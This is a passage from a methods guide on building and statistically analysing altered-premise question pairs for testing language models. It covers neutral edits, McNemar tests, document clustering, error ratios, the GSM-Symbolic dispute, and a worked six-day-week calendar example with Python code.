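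That question has another weakness, because a model can answer it by copying "Italy" from the premise. Yamin and colleagues also ask which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if New York were in Canada, and this question can serve as a control. The answer is still France, so a model that replies "Canada" is applying the premise where it is irrelevant.

The wording shouldn't suggest that the answer must be unusual. The MatheMagic prompts place the model "in a world where mathematical notation has changed". This signals an assumption, but it would be false in a default version and may also lead the model to give a different answer when the usual one is correct. One of the nine rules rotates the digits of each number, which often leaves the number unchanged (52 rotated by two places is still 52). Qwen2.5-72B did worse on this rule when the prompt explained it, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest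 that the model was biased towards giving a new answer even when the rule changed nothing.

Clear wording recovers only part of the drop in score. Jang and colleagues tried three hints telling Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typing errors and that it should follow the instructions. On the altered AIME problems, its score rose from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%, still far below its 72.8% on the originals. Yan and colleagues gave o1 a similar instruction, which also helped only partly. Comparing scores on the altered version with and without the sentence about typing errors gives a rough idea of how much of a gap comes from models treating the altered premise as a mistake and correcting it.

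The tester can also ask the model to end its reply by naming any condition it changed or ignored, which would reveal some corrections that don't show in the final answer. This request must appear in both versions. The tester should also check that it doesn't lower the default score, since the extra field in Yang and Wang's test seems to have made three models fail some sound problems they would otherwise have solved.

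## Is the gap larger than the effect of any rewording?

Even if the two versions are equally hard and the model accepts the premise, it may lose points simply because the text has changed. To interpret a 10-point gap, a tester needs to know how many points the model would lose after an edit of the same size that didn't change the meaning.

Yang and colleagues point out that in tests for social bias, every edit changes both the factor of interest and the wording that expresses it. A tester can turn a male patient into a female one by changing the pronouns or by writing "female" in the notes, and a model may respond differently to each. Researchers in causal inference call such an edit a *compound treatment*. Tests that change the number base have the same problem, since "in base 9" and "using only the digits 0 to 8" express much the same premise.

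### How much a harmless edit changes

Yang and colleagues took 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, leaving out those where gender matters clinically. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers of an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Paraphrasing one sentence instead changed 14.1%, so the model's apparent sensitivity to gender may be mostly sensitivity to wording. A 70-billion-parameter version changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a small but statistically significant difference.

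They also revisited an earlier study of how two Llama models advise patients. It used 100 patient descriptions, three yes-or-no questions about each, and four edits: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding hesitant phrases such as "I think", and adding colourful language. With two models and five measures of change, this made 120 tests. The edit had a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase in only 5 of them, all involving colourful language and the smaller model.

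The 120 tests provide less evidence than 120 independent tests would, because they apply five measures to the same 24 comparisons. The five positive results come from only two of those comparisons. A study of 100 descriptions could also miss moderate effects. The result undermines the earlier evidence that these models are especially sensitive to gender, but doesn't show that gender has no effect on them.

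The method can detect real effects. When the models were asked whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's, far more than a paraphrase did. On 4,472 short biographies, the method also detected a slight tendency in two other models to favour "professor" over "nurse" for men.

The size of the edit also matters. When Yang and colleagues' paraphrases changed 60% of the tokens instead of 5%, the smaller Llama model's rate of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% on whether patients could manage at home, and from 5% to 13% on whether they should visit a clinic. Comparing a heavy edit with a one-word paraphrase would therefore exaggerate the effect of the heavy edit.

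### Neutral edits for altered-premise pairs

Counting how often a model's answer changes works for tests of bias, but not for altered-premise pairs, because a perfect model changes its answer every time. The tester should compare accuracy instead.

Answering this question requires a third version of the task, made with a *neutral edit*, which changes the default wording about as much as the altered premise does but leaves the correct answer unchanged. Default accuracy minus neutral accuracy estimates how much rewording alone lowers accuracy. Neutral accuracy minus altered accuracy is the part of the gap that rewording doesn't explain, although it may still include the effects of other problems, such as an auxiliary demand.

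Suppose the default version begins "Assume that every number in this task, including the answer, is in base 10" and the altered version replaces 10 with 9. A neutral edit of the same size could replace "every" with "each". Making the same edit to the altered version as well shows whether the gap depends on one phrasing.

Yang and colleagues measure the size of an edit as the smallest number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to make it, divided by the number of tokens in the original. In one description of 58 tokens, the gender swap changed one token, so the matching paraphrase also changed one, replacing "somewhat intense ache" with "fairly intense ache". GPT-5.2 wrote the paraphrases and had up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point of the target size.

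It succeeded for 98% of the gender edits, but for only 43 of the 196 edits that changed more than a fifth of the text. In the other cases, the researchers kept a paraphrase that changed too little. This makes the effect of the edit under study look larger by comparison, so the five positive results are slightly less secure than they seem.

Benchmarks with invented names face the same difficulty, because they replace so much of each text. MemoReason has ten versions of its documents, but none is a paraphrase, so its results don't directly show how much of the gap comes from rewording. Rewording is probably not the main cause, though, since most models did not clearly lose accuracy on reasoning questions about the same replaced texts when the answers were unchanged.

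A neutral edit must also preserve the task's meaning. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026), which is about testing models' forecasts on past events, recommends that a model other than the one under test write the paraphrases. Automatic checks then reject paraphrases that change the meaning, vary the wording too little or hint at the outcome. For altered-premise tasks, a similarity score is a weak check, because "base 9" and "base 10" are very similar phrases but set different tasks. It is safer to have someone solve the reworded task and confirm that the answer is the same.

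One rewording per question may not be enough. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, write a model's score on question *i* as φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ, where θᵢ is the model's capability on the question, s(xᵢ) is the shift caused by its particular wording, and εᵢ is random error. Benchmarks usually give each question only one wording. Repeating the question in the same wording averages out the random error but not the shift, so a tester needs several neutral edits to estimate the shift.

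Jo and Wilson assume that these shifts average zero over all the natural wordings of a question. If so, and if the original wording is typical, neutral edits should not change accuracy on average. A consistent drop suggests that the original wording helps the model, perhaps because the model saw it in training. On a published benchmark, accuracy may therefore drop partly because the model can no longer rely on its memory of the exact text. Subtracting the drop would then remove part of what the tester wants to measure.

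A heavier paraphrase can help investigate this. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) requires its paraphrases to keep nearly the same content and length as the original but share at most 5% of their five-word sequences with it, so that no memorised phrase remains. The more the wording changes, the harder it is to preserve the meaning. If a heavy paraphrase lowers accuracy on published questions but not on similar new ones, memorised wording is a likely cause.

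### A worked example with 200 pairs

Once the scores are in, the tester has to check that the gap isn't just chance. Suppose a model answers 200 pairs as follows:

| | Altered version right | Altered version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Default version right** | 150 | 30 |
| **Default version wrong** | 10 | 10 |

The model gets 180 of the default versions right (90%) and 160 of the altered ones (80%), a gap of 10 points. In 160 pairs it gets both versions right or both wrong, so only the other 40 pairs are evidence of a difference. In 30 of those it gets only the default version right, and in 10 it gets only the altered version right.

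If the altered premise made no difference, each of those 40 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The *exact McNemar test* calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10:

p = 2 × [C(40, 0) + C(40, 1) + … + C(40, 10)] / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.002

C(40, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* pairs out of 40, and the leading 2 allows for an uneven split in either direction. A gap this large would arise by chance in about one in 450 such tests. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the gap is 4 to 16 points.

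The two accuracy scores alone are not enough to calculate this result. Scores of 90% and 80% could also come from 20 pairs that all favour the default version, with p about 0.000002, or from 40 pairs that favour the default version and 20 that favour the altered one, with p about 0.01. Testers should therefore publish all four counts.

If the model scores 86% after a neutral edit, rewording accounts for 4 of the 10 points. The remaining 6 require a separate test between the neutral and altered versions. If the model answers only the neutral version correctly in 26 pairs and only the altered version correctly in 14, p is about 0.08. The 10-point gap is clearly larger than zero, but 200 pairs are too few to show that it is larger than the effect of rewording. With 400 pairs in the same proportions, p would be about 0.01.

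Keeping only the questions that the model got right in the default version exaggerates the gap. In this example, that would leave 180 pairs with a default score of 100% and an altered score of 83%, a gap of almost 17 points. Some of the extra 7 points come from luck, because the selection keeps the lucky successes on the default version and drops the unlucky failures. A tester who wants to select questions this way should choose them on one run and measure the gap on another.

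Tighidet and colleagues report that replacing real names with invented ones in MemoReason turned some correct answers wrong and some wrong answers correct. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered a question correctly with real names, it got the invented variants wrong 5.5% of the time. When it answered an invented variant correctly, it got the real version wrong 2.1% of the time. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 8.8% and 7.2%, too close to show a clear difference. Llama's overall gap was only 1.4 points because many changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out.

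### Questions from the same document

The McNemar test assumes that the pairs are independent, which is often false. MemoReason's 12,000 questions with invented names come from only 100 documents, and if one document is confusing, the model may fail many of the questions about it. Treating the questions as independent would make the confidence interval far too narrow.

Tighidet and colleagues calculate a confidence interval for the gap by resampling whole documents. They draw 100 documents at random from the original 100, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They keep every question and variant from each document drawn, and recalculate the gap. They repeat this many times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a gap of 7.8 points on reasoning questions whose answers change, with an interval from 5.0 to 10.8.

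If the gaps for the 12 questions from each document had a correlation of only 0.1, the effective number of questions would fall by a factor of 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1, so the 1,200 original questions would carry about as much information as 570 independent ones. Adding new documents would help much more than adding variants of the same documents, which would help only a little.

### Repeated sampling

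Most models choose their words partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same prompt. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Asking each question several times shows how much of a gap could come from this randomness. It also distinguishes questions the model always fails from those it sometimes fails.

Tighidet and colleagues ran two models at three temperatures, repeating each run three times at temperatures above zero. The gap for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct was 3.2 points at temperature 0 and 3.5 at temperature 1, while the gap for Qwen3.5-27B stayed at 2.9. Randomness in the models' word choice evidently doesn't explain either gap.

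Repeated sampling can't replace a neutral edit, however. Yang and colleagues also compared their four edits with the variation between ten answers to the unchanged prompt. In 14 of the 24 comparisons, the edit's effect was significantly larger than this variation, but in 12 of those 14 it was not significantly larger than the effect of a paraphrase. A tester who had compared the edits only with repeated samples would have reported all 14 as real effects.

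If a model answers each of 200 pairs ten times, the sample size is still 200, so the tester should average the ten scores for each version of a task before comparing the two versions.

### The dispute over GSM-Symbolic

GSM-Symbolic, which gives 100 grade-school maths problems new names and numbers, shows how much the choice of statistical test matters. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared each model's scores on 50 new sets of problems with its score on the 100 originals. They treated the original score as exact, and by this test the scores of most models they examined had changed significantly.

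But a score on 100 problems is uncertain. Gemma2-9B got 87 of them right, which gives a 95% interval of about 79% to 92%. Its score of 79.1% on the new versions is just inside that interval.

In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) allowed for uncertainty in both scores and found no significant difference for 21 of the 25 models. Three did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better. The researchers also tested for a general trend in two sets of seven models, chosen to be as unrelated as possible. The p-values were 0.047 and 0.078, which they call weak evidence of a drop.

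The test Ivanova and colleagues used may miss real drops because it treats the original and new problems as unrelated sets. They had no results for individual problems, so they couldn't match each new problem with its original. Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the models, kept the results for each problem and resampled whole templates. With this analysis, they found significant changes in 8 of the 20.

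They then changed the wording and layout of the solved examples in the prompt. For five of the eight models, the gap was no longer significant in any of four new formats. A gap that depends on how the examples are phrased is poor evidence of a general inability to reason, though it may still reflect memorised patterns. The result means little for Llama 3 8B, one of the five, because its accuracy fell sharply in two of the formats and it often gave no answer.

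Larger numbers are another possible cause. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' published example template, the original problem has 62 toys but the new versions have between 100 and 500. From separate tests of addition, Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time with the published ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's actual drop of 5.9 points. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points. One template also may not represent the other 99. When Długosz and colleagues corrected for the size of the numbers, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

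Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that modern models rarely make mistakes with numbers of this size. Gemma2-9B's written calculations were 98.9% correct on the original benchmark and 98.3% on the new problems. For a problem with four calculations, this difference would lower the score by about 2 points, much less than the model's 8-point drop.

They also reject the statistical assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues, though they accept that their own results are not significant under those assumptions. In their view, a model that truly understands a problem will solve it every time, whatever names it contains, so any failure on a renamed version of a solved problem is evidence that the model does not truly understand it.

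Inconsistent answers aren't evidence of memory, though perfect consistency is a reasonable standard for an ideal reasoner. A model that had never seen any of the problems would still sometimes solve the original and fail the renamed version (a loss), and sometimes do the reverse (a gain). Memory should produce more losses than gains, and in the worked example there are 30 losses and 10 gains.

### Ceilings, floors and the error ratio

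A gap is hard to interpret when either score is close to 0% or 100%, because a weak model has few points to lose and a strong one may make few mistakes even on a harder task.

The spread of scores also shrinks as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%. If the questions are independent, the standard error of a score on 100 questions is 5 points at 50% accuracy but only about 2 points at 95%. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that scores varied more between sets when the problems were harder, and took this as a sign that the models had difficulty matching patterns. Ivanova and colleagues point out that the spread would grow anyway as accuracy fell towards 50%.

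For strong models, error rates are useful alongside accuracy. The *error ratio* is the error rate on the altered versions divided by the error rate on the default versions. The table gives the results for three models on all MemoReason questions, with accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Real names | Invented names | Gap in points | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67 | 92.30 | 3.37 | 1.78 |
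| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.92 | 75.61 | 5.31 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.25 | 76.88 | 1.37 | 1.06 |

Claude's accuracy falls by only 3.37 points, but its error rate rises from 4.33% to 7.70%, so it makes 1.78 times as many errors. That is the highest ratio of the nine models, although OLMo-3-7B-Think has the largest drop in accuracy. The ratio may matter more than the drop to someone who relies on Claude to read unfamiliar documents, because it indicates how many more mistakes to expect than with familiar ones.

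When errors are rare, the ratio is very sensitive to faulty questions. If faults in the invented texts caused 2 percentage points of Claude's errors on them, the corrected ratio would be about 1.3, or about 2.4 if faults caused as many errors in the default versions. The ratio is also unreliable when there are few errors to count. A model that makes one error on the default versions and three on the altered ones has a ratio of 3, which could easily be chance.

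The error ratio understates large losses when accuracy is low. A model that falls from 20% to 10% accuracy has lost half its correct answers, but its errors rise only from 80% to 90%, a ratio of 1.13. The *odds ratio* treats high and low accuracy symmetrically. The odds of a correct answer are the proportion right divided by the proportion wrong, so they are 9 at 90% accuracy and 4 at 80%, a ratio of 2.25. A fall from 20% to 10% gives the same ratio.

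The scale also affects how much of a gap seems to come from rewording. In the worked example, accuracy falls from 90% to 86% after the neutral edit and to 80% with the altered premise. Rewording therefore lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points, and the altered premise lowers it by another 6. But the error rate rises from 10% to 14% and then to 20%, so rewording multiplies it by 1.40 and the altered premise by 1.43, which makes the two effects almost equal. A tester should therefore report all three accuracy scores so that readers can calculate either measure.

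The probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers can reveal changes that accuracy misses. If the probability of the right answer falls from 95% to 85%, it is still the most likely answer, so the model's score doesn't change. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, measures based on probabilities detected moderate effects far more reliably than counts of changed answers did. But these probabilities mean little for long, open-ended answers, and many commercial models don't provide them.

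## How to write a pair, step by step: a calendar question

The four conditions are easier to meet while writing a pair than to check afterwards. For example, a question might ask which day of the week comes a given number of days after another. The default version uses the usual seven-day week, and the altered version uses a six-day week with no Sunday.

Calendar questions are suitable because models seem to have a stored procedure for the usual week. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, represents the days as seven separate states arranged in a circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that the same model works out which month comes six months after August by ordinary addition, 6 + 8 = 14, and then converts 14 into February.

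The model uses the same addition for days of the week, and it answered 92% of those questions correctly for steps of up to seven days. But it couldn't do the equivalent sums written as plain arithmetic with remainders. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports the same failure in two models. The model therefore seems to have learned a way of converting the sum back into a day that is specific to the usual week, and a six-day week changes that step.

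The question should give a starting day of the week rather than a date, because models may have memorised which day a date falls on. *Compute the Interactions, Not the Attributes* (2026) asked models for the day of the week of 100 dates. Without reasoning first, models with at least 4 billion parameters got 34% to 84% right, in replies of 7 to 12 tokens, too short to include a written calculation. No model correctly named the day in the traditional Chinese sixty-day cycle for more than 4% of the same dates.

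### A flawed first draft

The default version of the draft is "What weekday comes 30 days after a Monday?" The altered version puts "There is no Sunday" in front of it.

With the usual seven-day week, 30 days is four weeks and two days, so the answer is Wednesday. With a six-day week, it is exactly five weeks, so the answer is Monday. The altered version is easier because there are no days left over to count. A model could also get it right by repeating the only day named in the question.

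"There is no Sunday" also leaves unclear which day follows Saturday. One reader may assume it is Monday. Another may assume that the day after Saturday still exists under another name, so the week still has seven days and the answer is still Wednesday. Using the key, the tester would mark this second reader wrong and count a reasonable interpretation as a default answer.

Models can't be relied on to point out the gap. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 11 models on requests for recommendations that rested on a faulty premise. On average, the models detected the fault 51.5% of the time, and they did worst when the request left out necessary information. If the same holds for puzzles, most models will choose one interpretation and answer without mentioning the gap.

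"Weekday" is ambiguous too, because many people use it only for Monday to Friday. Gupta and colleagues needed a footnote to explain that their use of the word includes the weekend. "Day of the week" avoids the problem.

### The repaired pair

The repaired default version reads:

> Assume that the week has seven days, in this order: Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday, Friday, Saturday, Sunday. After the last day, the list starts again from the first. This is deliberate. Which day of the week comes 45 days after a Friday? End your reply with a line that contains only the name of that day.

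The altered version replaces "seven" with "six" and leaves out Sunday. Everything else is identical, including the statement that the premise is deliberate.

Counting 45 days takes the same steps in both calendars because 42 days are a whole number of weeks in each, either six weeks of seven days or seven weeks of six. That leaves three days to count from Friday. These are Saturday, Sunday and Monday in the usual week, and Saturday, Monday and Tuesday in the six-day week, so the answers are Monday and Tuesday.

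The starting day also matters. Three days after Monday is Thursday in both weeks, so a pair that started on Monday would not show which week the model used. A count that starts on Friday runs past the end of the list in both versions. Feucht and colleagues found that most of Llama's errors on steps within one cycle came from counts that ran past the end, so a pair would be badly matched if this happened in only one version.

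The instruction about the last line helps the tester separate wrong answers from unreadable ones. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), a benchmark of calendar and clock questions, measures correctness and valid formatting separately. Llama-3.1-8B scored zero on the benchmark's program-generated questions with a minimal prompt, because it mostly repeated the prompt. It scored 31.8% when the prompt explained the rules and the answer format. The same explanation raised the share of validly formatted answers from Phi-4, another small model, from 74.6% to 97.8%, but lowered its share of correct answers from 40.8% to 35.8%.

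### The supporting versions

The pair needs three more versions, which use the same wording wherever possible.

| Version | Days in the list | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Monday to Sunday | 45 days after a Friday | Monday |
| Altered | Monday to Saturday | 45 days after a Friday | Tuesday |
| Comprehension check | Monday to Saturday | The day after Saturday | Monday |
| Premise removed | No list | 45 days after a Friday | Monday |
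| Neutral edit | Monday to Saturday, then Restday | 45 days after a Friday | Monday |

In the comprehension check, the tester should also ask about a day such as Tuesday, for which the answer is Wednesday in either week. For their check on number bases, Wu and colleagues used 100 numbers that require a carry and 100 that don't. The tester should ask the same questions under the seven-day premise, where the day after Saturday is Sunday.

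Removing the premise should bring back the usual answer, Monday.

The neutral edit renames Sunday as Restday, so the week still has seven days and the answer is still Monday. The altered premise replaces one word and deletes another, so the neutral edit should also change a second word, such as "starts" to "begins", to keep the two edits about the same size.

Restday isn't perfectly neutral, because an unfamiliar name may make the task harder for a model that has memorised the seven usual ones. A second neutral edit that keeps all the names would help show whether it does. Yang and colleagues made a simple edit of this kind in their medical tests by putting the same irrelevant sentence, about a family member coming to the appointment, before every prompt. Here the sentence could be "The kitchen has a blue door."

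Yang and colleagues also tested a change that should make no difference, adding a year to a patient's age before asking whether the patient was male. The calendar equivalent is to replace 45 with 87, which is 84 + 3 and gives the same two answers. If accuracy differs much between 45 and 87, the size of the number matters, and the tester should use the same numbers in both versions of every pair.

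### A slip that looks like the default answer

In this pair, as in some base-9 sums, the default answer is one step before the right one. A model that uses the six-day week but counts Friday as the first of the three days will answer Monday and appear to have used the usual week. Such off-by-one errors may be common. In *Compute the Interactions, Not the Attributes*, between 62% and 96% of the models' wrong answers were off by one day, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong days at random.

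The default version can be used to estimate how often this happens, because the same slip there produces Sunday. Suppose a model answers one day too early in 6 of 200 default versions and in 46 of 200 altered ones. About 6 of the 46 are probably slips, and the other 40 are better evidence that the model used the seven-day week.

An eight-day week, with Restday after Sunday, provides another check. The question asks which day falls 59 days after a Saturday. Both 59 ÷ 7 and 59 ÷ 8 leave a remainder of 3, so the answer is Tuesday in the usual week and Monday in the longer one. The default answer now comes one day after the right one, and a model that stops counting a day early will answer Restday. If a model often gives the default answer in both altered weeks, stopping early can't explain it.

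### Is a six-day week really unfamiliar?

The Soviet Union had a six-day working week from 1931 to 1940. The rest day fell on the 6th, 12th, 18th, 24th and 30th of each month, and some calendars numbered the days from first to sixth. A model's training data probably covers this, but it would be little help with the question because the cycle restarted every month, so a 31st was an extra day and the last week of February was short. Newspapers also kept printing the usual names of the days, including Sunday.

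A model is more likely to have had practice with this calculation from ordinary business questions. If a shop closes on Sundays, its 45th working day after a Friday is a Tuesday, by the same calculation as in the altered question. A model could treat the altered question as one about working days, count every day except Sunday, and answer correctly without adapting to a new kind of week.

The tester can find out whether this matters by removing a different day, such as Wednesday. Few businesses close only on Wednesdays, but the calculation is no harder. In a week without Wednesday, the day 45 days after a Monday is Friday instead of Thursday. If the gap is much larger when Wednesday is removed than when Sunday is removed, the model is probably benefiting from practice with Sundays off.

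### Drafting rules

The repairs suggest some rules for other tasks:

- **Write the altered version first.** It needs the full premise, which the default version can then copy. A writer who starts with the default version tends to leave its assumptions unstated.
- **State the new condition completely.** In chess, "the knights and bishops swap starting places" describes a position, while "the knights don't start on their usual squares" leaves the reader to guess it.
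- **Choose the values last.** List the steps that each version requires, then look for values that make the two lists match. For sums in two number bases, that means the same number of carries.
- **Make sure that the answers differ and that the default answer is still possible.** If the default answer were Sunday, a model might notice that Sunday isn't in the list and start again, which it wouldn't do with Monday.
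- **Work out what a lazy strategy would score.** A model might repeat a day from the question or give the same answer every time. Neither should do better than guessing.
- **Keep the same style in both versions.** Feucht and colleagues' results show why, since Llama could count days but failed at the same arithmetic without them. A default version about weekdays and an altered version about remainders would measure that difference as well.
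- **Replace ambiguous words even when they appear in both versions.** "Weekday" might do little harm to a question whose answer is Tuesday but mislead a model when the answer is Saturday.

### From one pair to a family of items

One pair can't measure a gap, but a short program can produce many more like it. In Python, the central part is:

```python
DAYS = ["Monday", "Tuesday", "Wednesday", "Thursday",
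        "Friday", "Saturday", "Sunday"]

def make_pair(missing, start, n):
    i = DAYS.index(missing)
    seven = DAYS[i+1:] + DAYS[:i+1]
    six = seven[:-1]
    def answer(week):
        return week[(week.index(start) + n) % len(week)]
    return seven, six, answer(seven), answer(six)
```

The function lists the seven days with the missing day last, drops that day to make the shorter week, and counts *n* days along each list. For a missing Sunday, a start on Friday and 45 days, it should return Monday for the seven-day week and Tuesday for the six-day week. The tester should compare its output with a few more pairs solved by hand before using the function.

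The two divisions leave the same remainder *r* whenever *n* = 42*k* + *r*, with *r* between 0 and 5. The program can therefore go through every combination of missing day, starting day, *r* from 1 to 5 and *k* from 1 to 20. It should discard any pair whose two answers are the same or whose default answer is the missing day. This leaves 200 pairs for each missing day, or 1,400 in total.

Removing a different day each time also lowers the score a model can get by always giving the same answer. If Sunday were always the missing day, a model could score 40% on the altered versions by always answering Tuesday. Over all 1,400 pairs, each day is the right answer equally often, so a constant answer scores only 14%.

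However, the 1,400 pairs contain only 70 combinations of missing day, starting day and remainder, because changing *k* just adds whole weeks. The pairs are therefore not independent, so a tester calculating a confidence interval should resample whole combinations, as Tighidet and colleagues did with documents.

The program should also have several templates, perhaps one about a delivery and another about a course of medicine, because a single style of question can be narrow. In *When 1+1 ≠ 2*, three small models trained on 60,011 program-made questions scored 36 to 47 points lower on 500 questions written to sound natural than on new questions from the same programs. People who haven't seen the answer key need to check each template separately.

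These questions may be too easy for strong models. *Compute the Interactions, Not the Attributes* reports that Qwen3.8-27B, when it could reason first, correctly named 86% of days in the sixty-day cycle, a task that takes a much longer calculation. If a model scores nearly 100% on both versions, the tester can make both harder by the same amount, for example by using each answer as the starting day for another count. The program then has to check that every intermediate day exists in both weeks.

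### What to report

A report on the test should include:

- the full text of every version, including the neutral edits and the comprehension check, and the program with the random seed used to select pairs
- the rules for discarding pairs, and how many pairs each rule removed
- the exact model, the date, the temperature, the amount of reasoning allowed, and whether the model could run code, since one line of code solves both versions
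- how many people solved each version without seeing the key, how accurate they were, how long they took, and any other interpretation they noticed
- accuracy on the default, neutral and altered versions, each with a confidence interval, and accuracy with the premise removed
- accuracy on the comprehension check under both premises
- the number of pairs in which the model got both versions right, only the default, only the altered, or neither
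- the tests of the default version against the altered one and of the neutral version against the altered one, and how they allow for related pairs
- the default-answer rate, the rate expected from random errors (20% for a six-day week), and how often the model was one day early in the default version
- the number of replies with no readable answer, which *When 1+1 ≠ 2* counts as wrong
- results for each missing day and each template, so that one odd case can't hide in the average
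- results on a control benchmark that went through the same rewriting, if the default questions came from a published test, as Cheng and colleagues recommend
- whether the pairs or the program were public before the test, and which templates the tester has kept private.
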